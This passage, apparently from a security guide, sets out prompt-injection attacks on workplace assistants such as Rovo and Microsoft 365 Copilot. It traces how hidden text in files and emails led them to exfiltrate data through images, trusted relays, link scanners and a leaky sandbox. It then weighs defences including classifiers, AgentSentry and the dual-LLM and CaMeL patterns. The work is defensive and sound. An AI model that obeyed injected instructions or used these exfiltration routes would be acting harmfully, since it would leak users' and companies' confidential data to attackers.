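Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and then open that address.

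PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The label is a little too strong for the demonstration, since the user has to upload the attacker's file. It fits better when the hidden text arrives in a support ticket, which PromptArmor lists as another possible source. A customer can then write the instruction directly into a system that the company's staff and assistant both read, just as anyone can email the shop's support assistant.

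The attack on Rovo succeeded even when an administrator had switched off web search, because the setting removed the search function but left the tool that opens search results. An administrator would reasonably have assumed that the setting stopped Rovo from contacting the web. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed images from its answers, which gave attackers a second way to send data out.

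PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the company, then did not respond to over two months of follow-up messages.

#### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak one year on. As in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieves an outsider's email while answering an ordinary question, the injection classifier misses it, and Copilot follows the instructions inside. The three attacks differ in how they get the data out.

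In one chain (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot's answer contained an image, and Bing, a trusted Microsoft service, made a separate request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), notes that this channel resembles SearchLeak's, though SearchLeak needed a click.

The chain that used saved files (CVE-2026-124132) worked outside the chat window. The attacker's email had Copilot create a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, reports that Microsoft's servers requested the link between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. The attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The timing and form of the requests were consistent with automated link inspection,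 which would mean that a feature that checks links for danger was sending out the data.

The code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) gave the most direct route. Copilot can write and run small programs in an isolated environment, and Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. The researchers found they could bypass the isolation and send data straight to an outside server. Tamilselvan concludes that settings that tell programs how to connect, which a program can ignore, are no substitute for a block in the network itself.

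Cato AI Labs used other AI agents to help with the search. According to Antipov, the researchers directed the agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. Automated jailbreaks work similarly.

### Trusted services as relays

A content security policy limits which sites the browser may contact, but not what those sites do next. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain, the browser followed the policy and contacted only approved Microsoft addresses, but Microsoft's own services then made the second request. One approved service that fetches any address it is given is therefore enough to bypass the policy. Taler recommends reviewing the list of approved sites for any that fetch an address supplied by a user. Previews, image searches, translation pages and photo resizers can all do this.

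Such services end up on the list because a company approves the domains it controls, and reviewers are unlikely to examine every feature on a domain as large as Bing's. The entry in the SearchLeak policy covered all of Bing's subdomains. An entry for a single address that serves stored pictures would have been harder to abuse.

The other cases did not involve the browser. Grok and Rovo used tools to reach the web, as ChatGPT's research agent had in ShadowLeak. Even a perfect browser policy would not have stopped these leaks, or those through the saved files and code sandbox in ReLeak. Each route needs its own limit, applied by the program that makes the request. New features add routes, as happened when Copilot's abilities to write files and run code each gave data another way out.

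Apart from the injection, most of the weaknesses in these chains were ordinary ones that web security teams have dealt with for decades, such as a filter that missed one form of link, a clean-up step that ran too late, a setting with a misleading name and a sandbox with a gap in its network rules. Teams may have rated some of these as minor because an outsider couldn't previously get the application to write markup on an employee's screen. A team that adds a GenAI feature to an existing product should therefore re-examine old bugs it had judged harmless.

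### Repairs that left the design in place

Before SearchLeak, Varonis had used the same prefilled-link trick against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. SearchLeak then worked on the enterprise version, which is supposed to have stronger protections. CoSnitch also used a link that ran a prompt. Bing also appeared in more than one attack, serving as the relay in SearchLeak and again in ReLeak, which the researchers reported weeks after SearchLeak became public.

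Of the weaknesses in the chain, the entry point persisted the longest. Nearly two years after Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could still enter Copilot's context beside confidential files, and Copilot could still treat the email's contents as part of its task. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". The researchers sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to be pessimistic, but the sequence of fixes and new findings supports their view, at least for this product.

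Microsoft closed each reported route on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Closing known holes first is sensible, and each closure forces the next attacker to look for another. No one has a reliable way to stop a model from following injected instructions, and keeping outside email away from Copilot would remove a feature that many customers bought it for. But after EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked every service on its approved list for the relay behaviour. Two later attacks used Bing as a relay, which suggests that Microsoft either didn't check or missed some services.

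These cases also do not show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Researchers concentrate on widely used products and often return to one they already understand. Microsoft also publishes CVE entries for flaws in its online services, so it may appear to have more flaws than a company that never responds to vulnerability reports.

Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, about five to fix Reprompt and about eight to fix CoSnitch. It received the ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August and released the fixes between 17 September and 15 November, so each fix took between four and sixteen weeks. Until the fixes arrived, customers were exposed to working attacks they didn't know about. A shop that builds its support assistant on someone else's platform can expect to be in that position at times, which is a reason to limit what the assistant can read.

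### Checking the discoverers' claims

Varonis, Cato, Adversa AI and PromptArmor all sell security products or services, and giving a flaw a frightening name helps them advertise. Vendor advisories and CVE records confirm some of their claims, including that EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch were real and that Microsoft fixed them. The public record for ReLeak was thinner at first, because Faisal found two of the three CVE entries still marked as reserved when the research came out. The evidence for the Grok and Rovo attacks comes only from their discoverers. PromptArmor published pictures of a server log containing the stolen tickets. Adversa AI responsibly withheld its working attack text, but this makes its result harder for outsiders to repeat.

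Severity scores are less helpful than they appear, because a flaw's severity label and its numerical score are separate ratings, and a headline can use either. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives EchoLeak a score of 9.3, which counts as critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, which is medium on the CVSS scale.

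The US National Vulnerability Database gave SearchLeak a severity score of 7.5, higher than Microsoft's. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the difference to whether the attack needs the user to do anything. The database's score assumes that it doesn't. In Varonis's own account, the victim clicks a link, so Microsoft's score seems more accurate.

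CoSnitch also needed a click, but its score is 8.8. The CVE record, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the possible damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data as high. That may reflect the altered memory and the connected apps, though the record's title mentions only disclosure. The score for ReLeak's sandbox flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Because scores depend so much on judgement, a developer learns more from how an attack got in, what it could read and how the data left than from a difference of a point or two.

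### Demonstrations and criminal attacks

All of the attacks in this section were demonstrations by researchers, though some of the coverage suggests otherwise. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", which is how journalists usually describe criminals at work. *EchoLeak*'s subtitle calls that attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack did work on a product people were using, but according to SC Media, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

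The later cases look similar. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused CoSnitch, and the CVE record lists exploit code for it as unproven. According to Microsoft's advisory, customers don't need to do anything about CoSnitch. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Faisal's article attributes this statement to Cato, although its subheading attributes it to Microsoft. Coming from Cato, it is weaker evidence, because Cato can only report what it has heard, while Microsoft runs the servers and can search their logs.

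The broadest 2026 evidence on criminal use of these attacks is the low incident count that Infosecurity Magazine reported in August. Criminals do use AI as a tool, and TechRadar mentions phishing emails, malicious code and the selection of valuable targets. Those uses differ from stealing data through someone else's assistant.

Two reasons probably each explain part of the low count. The first is that criminals have easier options. A convincing phishing email can get a password, while a chain like EchoLeak takes skilled work and stops working when the vendor changes a server. The second is that victims don't notice. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. A Rovo user who reopened the chat found the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft. With the saved files in ReLeak, the data left minutes after the conversation ended, and it left from Microsoft's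 servers, where the customer's network monitoring couldn't record it.

The low number of known incidents is decent evidence against large-scale theft, which would probably have surfaced in some other way, such as stolen documents for sale. It is poor evidence against a few careful thefts from chosen companies. Finding these chains may also be getting easier, because AI agents can now do part of the searching for a research team, and criminals can run the same kind of agents.

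The shop using the support assistant might never find out about a leak. To investigate a suspected one, it would need to know which emails were in the context for each draft, which orders the assistant looked up, and which outside addresses the helpdesk page or any tool requested. The finished draft contains none of this, so if the shop doesn't record it at the time, nobody can reconstruct it later.

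## Training and filtering against injected instructions

In all of these attacks, the model followed text that an outsider had written. Model makers and developers can make that less likely in four main ways: training the model to rank instructions by source, marking the untrusted text, screening it with a classifier, or checking each tool call the model proposes. All four are probabilistic, meaning they lower the chance that an injection works without ruling it out.

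### Ranking instructions by source

Developers train a model to rank instructions using example conversations in which two sources conflict. The system prompt might limit the model to questions about customer orders, while a tool result contains an instruction to write a poem. Training rewards the answer that follows the higher-ranked source. The usual order is the system prompt, then the user, then tool results. The examples must also include legitimate requests from lower-ranked sources, such as a user asking for a shorter reply, or the model may learn to ignore its users.

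The model then has to apply the ranking to text unlike anything in its training. Ye and colleagues found that wording outweighs role tags, which suggests that the model may fail by treating a tool result that sounds like a user's message as if the user wrote it.

This protection comes with the model at no extra cost, but a developer can easily lose it. If the shop's code pastes a customer's email into the system prompt, the email gets the highest rank.

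### Marking untrusted text

With delimiting, the code puts a marker before and after each piece of untrusted text, and the system prompt instructs the model to treat everything in between as information. A fixed marker is weak because an attacker who learns it can copy it, so the code should generate a new one for each call. A related method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the real task is the last thing the model reads.

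*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared delimiting and repeating the request with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. On GPT-4o, delimiting left the average attack success rate almost unchanged, at 27 per cent compared with 26 per cent for no defence. The rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent for injections that were presented as tool documentation, but rose from 33 to 49 per cent for those presented as urgent instructions. Repeating the request worked better on GPT-4o, cutting the average to 19 per cent, but did little on Qwen3-Max. Both methods add almost no expense, but a developer has to test them on the model in use to know whether they help.

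### Classifiers that screen input

An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of injected and ordinary text. It looks for commands in outside content, unlike the monitors that follow a user's conversation. It scores each email, web page or tool result before the main model acts on it, and the code removes or blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

Ordinary content is also full of commands. Manuals contain instructions to press buttons, coworkers ask for replies by Friday, and nearly every email to the support assistant contains a request. In the AgentDojo comparison, a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa wrongly intervened in 61 to 65 per cent of harmless tasks, depending on the main model, and 10 to 18 per cent of attacks still succeeded. These results are for one detector at one setting, and newer detectors do much better. But any classifier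 of this kind has little to detect when an injection is worded as a normal request, like the one in EchoLeak.

### Checking a proposed tool call

Developers can also check the model's actions instead of the text it reads. Before the code runs a tool call the model has proposed, a separate check tests whether the call follows from the user's request. Task Shield, one defence of this kind, blocks steps that don't match the user's objective. This is difficult because the same call can be legitimate or malicious. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an invoice, emailing someone about it may be part of the task or the result of an injected instruction.

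AgentSentry, from February 2026, tries to establish where the idea came from. After each tool result, it saves the agent's state and runs several trial continuations, in which no tool call is carried out. The check has four main steps:

1. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the retrieved text is trying to direct the agent. If so, the model quotes the passage and names the action it would lead to.
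2. Ordinary code deletes the quoted passage and keeps the rest of the text.
3. The agent runs again with the user's real request and the cleaned text.
4. The code compares the new proposal with the original one.

The comparison gives a score,

S = p(a | request, original text) − p(a | request, cleaned text)

where a is the action the agent originally proposed and p is the share of trial runs in which the agent proposes it. With one run for each version of the text, S is 1 if the action disappears along with the deleted passage and 0 if it survives. AgentSentry raises an alarm if S is 1 and the action named in step 1 also disappears when the fixed question is asked about the cleaned text. Further rules look for a gradual shift over three tool results, or for an earlier injected action that turns up late.

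In one test, a user wanted to schedule a lunch, and the description of a calendar event told the agent to forward the user's unread email to an outsider. The agent first proposed looking up a contact, then creating the event. It still proposed both actions when that passage was cleaned from the text, so S was 0. Its third proposal was to read the unread email. It did not propose this with the cleaned text, and AgentSentry raised an alarm. The agent then continued from the cleaned text and finished scheduling the lunch.

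The table gives results for Qwen3-Max, the strongest of the three models tested, as percentages averaged over three types of attack. AttriGuard is another defence that reruns the agent to find the source of a proposed action.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked tasks completed safely | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 57.7 | 85.6 | 0 |
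| Delimiting | 28.1 | 60.3 | 85.6 | 0 |
| Repeating the request | 29.8 | 60.6 | 87.6 | 0 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 17.9 | 30.2 | 54.6 | 63.9 |
| Task Shield | 5.7 | 50.3 | 76.3 | 12.4 |
| AttriGuard | 7.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 23.7 |
| AgentSentry | 0 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 4.1 |

AgentSentry also stopped all 949 attacks on GPT-4o and all 949 on GPT-3.5-turbo. With a sample of that size for each model, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as 0.39 per cent.

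The columns on completed work matter as much as the first one. A filter that restricted which tools the agent could use also stopped every attack on Qwen3-Max, but the model then finished only 6 per cent of its harmless tasks. AgentSentry avoids most of this loss by letting the agent continue after an alarm. When Zhang and colleagues made it stop instead, no attack succeeded on the office tasks, but the share of attacked tasks completed safely fell from 92 to 55 per cent. With AgentSentry, the average harmless task took 38 seconds instead of 17 and cost more to run, because the agent used two and a half times as many tokens.

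In a harder test of 96 longer workflows, where the injection was delayed, stored in memory or split across several sources, 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. The researchers also designed 36 attack variations to defeat its mechanisms. Nineteen of them worked on an undefended agent, and two of those got past the defence. Both supplied a false fact, the wrong recipient for a message, and contained no instruction for the defence to delete. An email to the shop that only states a new contact address for an order could work the same way.

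AgentSentry reports this comparison as a test of its own method, and all three models are old, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The method also suits some products better than others because it trusts the user's request. The support assistant's requests arrive in the same untrusted emails as any injection, so the shop would have to check tool calls against its own standing task, such as drafting a reply about the sender's own orders.

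### Results for current models

Model makers report some of their own injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is unusually detailed. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for two models. Where two figures appear, the second is the rate with Anthropic's extra safeguards. In most rows, the safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

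| Test | Attempts | Were the attacks adaptive? | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: coding, tool use and computer use, 37 scenarios | 15 | No, a fixed set | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Coding, first attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Tuned to these scenarios | 9.3 / 2.1 | 2.7 / 0.4 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Tuned to these scenarios | 56.9 / 12.8 | 90.9 / 18.2 |
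| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Tuned to these scenarios | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | No, developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.6 / 0 | 2.1 / 0 |

The first row can't be compared with the others because it gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, while the other rows give the share of all attempts that work. On a single attempt, the benchmark figures were 0.1 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 0.4 per cent for Opus 5. The share of successful attempts can also be low even when most scenarios have been breached at least once. With the probes on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded on 12.8 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 but got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

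For the first coding test, Gray Swan tuned its attacker to the scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The attack was therefore not fully adaptive, and an attacker who could adjust to the new models' replies might do better.

Fewer results are available for other companies' models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from outside Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. These figures are for a fixed set of attacks and come from Anthropic's card, not the other companies' own. Gray Swan also tested the models under different conditions, running the Claude models without their injection probes but with other blocking classifiers, and rival models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

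When GPT-5.2 was current, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card had no figures showing how attack success rises as an attacker keeps trying. An outside test of that model found that jailbreak success rose from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent over several turns, but it measured attacks by hostile users, not injected text. None of these figures covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later.

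Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Even figures for the same model on the same benchmark are not always comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, while the later card gives 4.8 per cent. The rate rose because the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test set-up had changed between the two reports, not because the model had got worse.

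The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If attempts were independent, the last figure would have been 99 per cent. It was lower evidently because some targets resisted every attack in the set.

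### Why a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that someone wrote before the test, often against a different model. The result is an average,

(1/n) × (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ))

where s(x) is the chance that attack x succeeds. An adaptive attacker is looking for the largest s(x) among all the texts they could write and try within their budget. A defence can bring the average close to zero by blocking everything on the list, and things similar to it, while leaving the maximum near 1. The order of events also favours the attacker, who gets to see how the defence behaves before choosing an attack.

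In the coding tests in Anthropic's card, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Two attackers targeted the same version of Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios, each making 200 attempts per scenario. The first succeeded on 2.7 per cent of attempts. The second, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.9 per cent.

The weaker attacker ranked the models incorrectly, making Opus 5 look safer than Fable 5.1, while the stronger attacker reversed the order. Without probes, Claude Sonnet 5 did best against the stronger attacker, at 19.5 per cent, although it is not Anthropic's most capable model.

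A fixed set of attacks can also miss a weak component. When a safety classifier detects possible cyberattack or biology content in a request to Fable 5.1, the system passes the request to an older model. This seemed harmless on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded 0.06 per cent of the time on the older models and 0.07 per cent on Fable 5.1. With the stronger coding attacker, about 64 per cent of requests went to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

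Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who could train on the exact scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and repeated failures may give them away. These are good reasons not to read 90.9 per cent as a forecast. They are weaker for a product anyone can sign up for, because an attacker can practise in their own account, as Varonis did before CoSnitch. Someone attacking the support assistant can send harmless test emails from several addresses and learn a good deal from the replies.

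### The arithmetic of layers

Three filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. If all three miss the same attacks, 10 per cent still get through, and the second and third filters have added nothing. The general formula is

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

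Even a small overlap in what the filters miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks are worded so naturally that all three filters miss them, and that the filters err independently on the rest. If each filter misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, it misses about 8.2 per cent of the rest. The share that gets past all three is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05 per cent, which is about 20 times the 0.1 per cent expected if all their errors were independent. Almost all of that share comes from the attacks that every filter misses, so a fourth filter of the same kind would barely reduce it.

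The stronger coding test shows roughly how much the benefit of a second layer varies between models. Adding the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9 to 18.2 per cent, leaving about a fifth of the successes. About two-fifths remained for Fable 5 (86.9 to 34.1 per cent) and about four-fifths for Sonnet 5 (19.5 to 15.8 per cent). One possible reason is that the attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 were also harder for the probes to detect. Multiplying Sonnet 5's rate without the probes by the probes' miss rate on Opus 5 would therefore have underestimated its combined rate. Developers should measure each later filter on the attacks that got past the earlier layers.

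Filters that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. Chu goes further, arguing that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. That claim is too absolute for most products, where an injection leaves traces in both the incoming text and the resulting tool call, but it is a good argument against using three classifiers that all read the same email.

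Anthropic checks both the data coming in and the actions going out, and writes that an attack would have to defeat both checks "independently". This is better than putting two checks in the same place, but it doesn't make their errors statistically independent, because a believable request for an ordinary action may pass both. Layers can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, for example, handed requests to a model that was easier to hijack, an interaction Anthropic is working on.

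### Lower risk without a security boundary

These defences are worth using because they are easy to add and can have large effects. Model training comes with the product, delimiting takes a few lines of code, and a provider's classifier may need only a setting. In the browser test, Anthropic's safeguards reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. Such defences are especially useful against an attacker who plants the same text in many places and doesn't adapt it. If a poisoned web page reaches 10,000 users, cutting its success rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the expected number of victims from 500 to 10.

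Those averages are much less reassuring for a company facing a determined attacker. With the probes on, the stronger coding attacker still got through in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5. A security boundary has to hold whatever the attacker writes, as a parameterised query does. None of these defences meets that standard, and neither does a system prompt instruction to keep data confidential.

The evidence supports using training and filtering to reduce how often attacks succeed, but not to justify giving the model more access. Developers can check a design by assuming that the model will at some point do exactly what an attacker's text tells it to, and asking what would happen next. A simple filter is enough if the support assistant would only write one odd draft that an employee deletes, but more protection is needed if it can look up any customer's order for anyone who emails the shop.

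## Design patterns that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers can limit the damage from injected instructions even if they expect some to work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. This principle covers the model's output as well as its tool calls, because a reply can leak data through a link or contain instructions that affect another model later.

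They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard. Such an agent decides what to do next from what it has just read, so an injection in that text can change what it does. They don't expect better training or detection to fix this. They point to computer vision, where researchers have tried for over a decade to make models withstand deliberately altered images and still haven't succeeded. They therefore ask what narrower agents can do safely.

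Their doubt applies only to current language models. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different kind, which receives an origin label with each piece of text and uses the labels throughout processing so that it can suppress instructions from sources without authority. A shop that rents a model from a provider can't rebuild it this way, so for now the code around the model has to provide the separation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to arrange that code.

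### Action-selector

The model reads a request and picks an action from a fixed list. Ordinary code carries out the action and shows the result to the user, without ever returning it to the model. A customer service chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point to the password settings, or point to the payment settings. The model can also fill in blanks in some actions, such as a product name in a prepared database query.

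An injection in an order record or a web page has no effect because the model never reads either. A hostile request can still make the model pick the wrong action or fill in a blank with an unexpected value. Every action on the list therefore has to be safe no matter who requests it, and the code has to check the filled-in values as it would check input from a web form.

This is the most secure of the six patterns and the least useful. The model can't summarise a document, compare two products, answer a question in its own words or help with a request the developers didn't foresee.

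### Plan-then-execute

Here the model may read the results of its actions, but it has to commit to a list of actions first. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their manager, John Doe. Before reading the calendar, the model plans one call to read today's entries, then another to email John at his work address, leaving only the body of the email blank. The code will run only those two calls.

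Suppose also that an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an injection. The model reads the invitation while filling in the body of the email, and it may follow the injected instructions. The fixed plan prevents it from adding a third call or sending the email to someone else. But the attacker can still make the body say anything, such as announcing a false meeting or asking John to approve a payment, and John will receive it from someone he trusts.

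The gap is more serious when the recipient is the attacker. If the user asks for a reply to an email, the plan might be to read it, search the mailbox for the information the sender wants, and send an answer. All three steps are legitimate, but an injection in the email can still affect what the assistant searches for and get it to hide what it finds in the reply, using invisible characters.

Broad tools further weaken the protection a plan gives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Fixed plans also work poorly for tasks where the right next step may depend on what the last one found.

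*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to work out what a fixed plan can guarantee. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak. More exactly, if an injection lets an attacker distinguish two possible values of a secret, some input must let the attacker distinguish them with the reference agent too.

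Suppose a user has authorised an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant send the calendar, the assistant still passes, because a genuine request would have had the same result. It fails if the injection also makes it include a password-reset code.

Dongol shows that any fixed plan is secure in this sense if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. The result holds against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, as long as each injection makes only a single call. Withdrawing the tools after the untrusted text arrives but before the agent reads a secret isn't enough, because an injection can act before the tools are gone and send whatever private data the agent already had in memory.

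The agent loses those tools too, and the proof doesn't account for this loss, so even a system that refuses every tool call would satisfy it. The support assistant has to read an email before it can do anything else. If it lost its tools at that point, it couldn't look up an order.

### Map-reduce

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. In a simple design, one model reads every file, and a malicious file can contain instructions to send the others to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call examines each file, has no tools, and returns only whether the file is an invoice. A second step collects the files marked as invoices and sends them.

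An injection can now affect only the answer about its own file. The attacker gains little from having a file wrongly marked as an invoice, since a fake invoice would have the same effect. A job applicant could use an injection to raise their own CV's score, but not to lower a competitor's.

The second step is safe only if the attacker's text can't reach a model with tools. Ordinary code can combine the results, or a model can combine them using only values that code has checked, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. If the model that writes the covering email also reads the invoices, an injection in an invoice could make it misuse its tools.

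The pattern works for tasks that divide into independent pieces with narrow answers. Developers can't use it to check whether two contracts contradict each other, because no model reads both.

### Dual LLM

Map-reduce is a special case of a pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model finds, say, an email address in a document, ordinary code stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then have the code send a message to VAR1 without reading the address.

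An injection's text never reaches the privileged model, so it can't get that model to call a tool. But the injection can make the quarantined model return a false value, such as the attacker's address instead of the right one, and the privileged model will pass that value on unread.

The quarantined model can also leak anything it receives. In one of Dongol's test cases, a plan gives the model a user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks it to write a reply, and sends that reply to the stranger. An injection in the email makes the model copy the notes into the reply. The attacker needs no extra tool call, because the plan already sends the reply. Dongol then labeled the notes as private and added a rule against sending out anything derived from them. This stopped the leak but also blocked every legitimate reply, since the model had used the notes to write those too.

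The privileged model can't respond to a document's contents unless the developer lets some of them through. For example, a coding agent could receive a strictly formatted description of someone else's software, with names of no more than 30 characters, instead of the documentation itself. *Twin Agent* (2026) goes further and lets an agent that explores untrusted material send short hints to a safe agent that acts. Allowing more hint text makes the system more useful but less secure. The system has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might fit inside a hint.

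### Code-then-execute

The privileged model can also write its plan as a program. For the schedule example, the program would read the calendar, have a model without tools format the entries, and email the result to John. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle a request to notify everyone the user regularly works with, even though the names aren't known in advance. Untrusted text can still affect the content of each message as much as before.

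CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to close part of that gap. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL labels every value in the program with where it came from and who may read it. The software that runs the program checks these labels before each tool call and can refuse to send a confidential file to an address outside the file's list of readers, even if an injection supplied that address. It doesn't check whether the text sent to a permitted reader is true.

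Records that follow data can still miss information that leaks through a decision. In another of Dongol's cases, the program asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on a secret and reveal one bit of it. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks decisions and is designed to prevent this leak. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, deliberately doesn't track secrets through such decisions.

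The main drawback is that the plan has to cover in advance what might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the pattern to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes the whole program before any interaction, including checks such as whether the login page is showing. A quarantined model answers each check with yes or no. A malicious page could presumably still influence which branch runs, but it couldn't add a branch that the planner hadn't written.

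*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems right for tasks that are hard because the planner has to anticipate every case. Better planning won't help with a request to do whatever a colleague's email asks, because the planner isn't allowed to read the email.

### Context minimisation

The last pattern removes text from the context once it is no longer needed. When a customer tries to get a large discount from the car dealer's chatbot, the model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The code then deletes the message, so the model writes its answer using only the query's results, without seeing the instructions about the discount.

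The customer can still affect the query, and any text the model keeps for later steps can contain an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, looks up a diagnosis and explains it to the patient. Deleting the patient's message isn't enough if the summary repeats an injection from it. The developer can also delete the summary, which makes the explanation less personal, or restrict the summary to a format with no free text.

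### The support assistant with separated roles

In the first version of the support assistant, one model reads the email and can use all three tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, which suits the assistant because its task hardly varies. The developers can write the plans themselves instead of having a model do it. The new version has five parts.

| Part | What it reads | What it does |
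|---|---|---|
| Intake code | The sender's address, as verified by the mail system | Finds the sender's account |
| Reader, a model with no tools | The text of the email | Fills in a form with the type of request, from a list of ten, and an order number |
| Case code | The form and the shop's records | Runs the steps the developers wrote for that type of request, and works out any compensation |
| Writer, a model with no tools | The type of request, selected order details, the compensation and a help article | Writes the reply |
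| Saving code | The reply | Checks any discount against the amount the case code worked out, then saves the draft to the original ticket |

The reader is a quarantined model with a strictly limited output. The case code works like an action-selector with short fixed plans. Keeping the email away from the writer is context minimisation.

Suppose an attacker sends an email that looks like a complaint about a late parcel. Further down, the attacker gives another customer's email address and asks for that customer's order to be looked up and its delivery address included in the reply as a reference line.

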